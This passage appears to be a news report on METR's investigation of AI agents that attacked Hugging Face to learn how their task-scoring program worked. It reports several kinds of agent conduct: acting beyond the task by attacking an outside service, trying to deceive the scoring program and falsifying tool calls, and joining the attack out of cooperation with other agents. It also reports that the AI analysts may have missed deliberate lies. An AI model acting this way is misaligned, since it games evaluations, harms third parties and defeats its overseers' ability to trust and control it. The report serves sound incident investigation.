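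METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had been discussing the scoring program for more than two days, and the attack grew out of that project. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for answers. Activity also fell once the attack had produced nothing helpful about scoring, but this is weak evidence because many runs ended at about the same time, including those of the attack's main coordinators.

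The agents already had a way to produce the answers the tests required, yet they kept looking for ways to deceive the scoring program. This would have been hard to interpret from their actions alone, but their reasoning and messages show that they did it because they believed the program would read their logs and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

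The agents' reasoning is somewhat more credible because they tried to falsify their tool calls but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR doesn't know why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. Agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined it because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents. Someone at OpenAI mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators couldn't look into this because it was outside the agreed scope.

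METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its understanding of simpler incidents. People couldn't read so much text in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have noticed them.

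OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

The investigators couldn't rerun the main model with one input changed, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They couldn't, for example, tell the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers and see whether they still attacked. The conclusion about motive therefore depends on the agents' words and the order of events. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.
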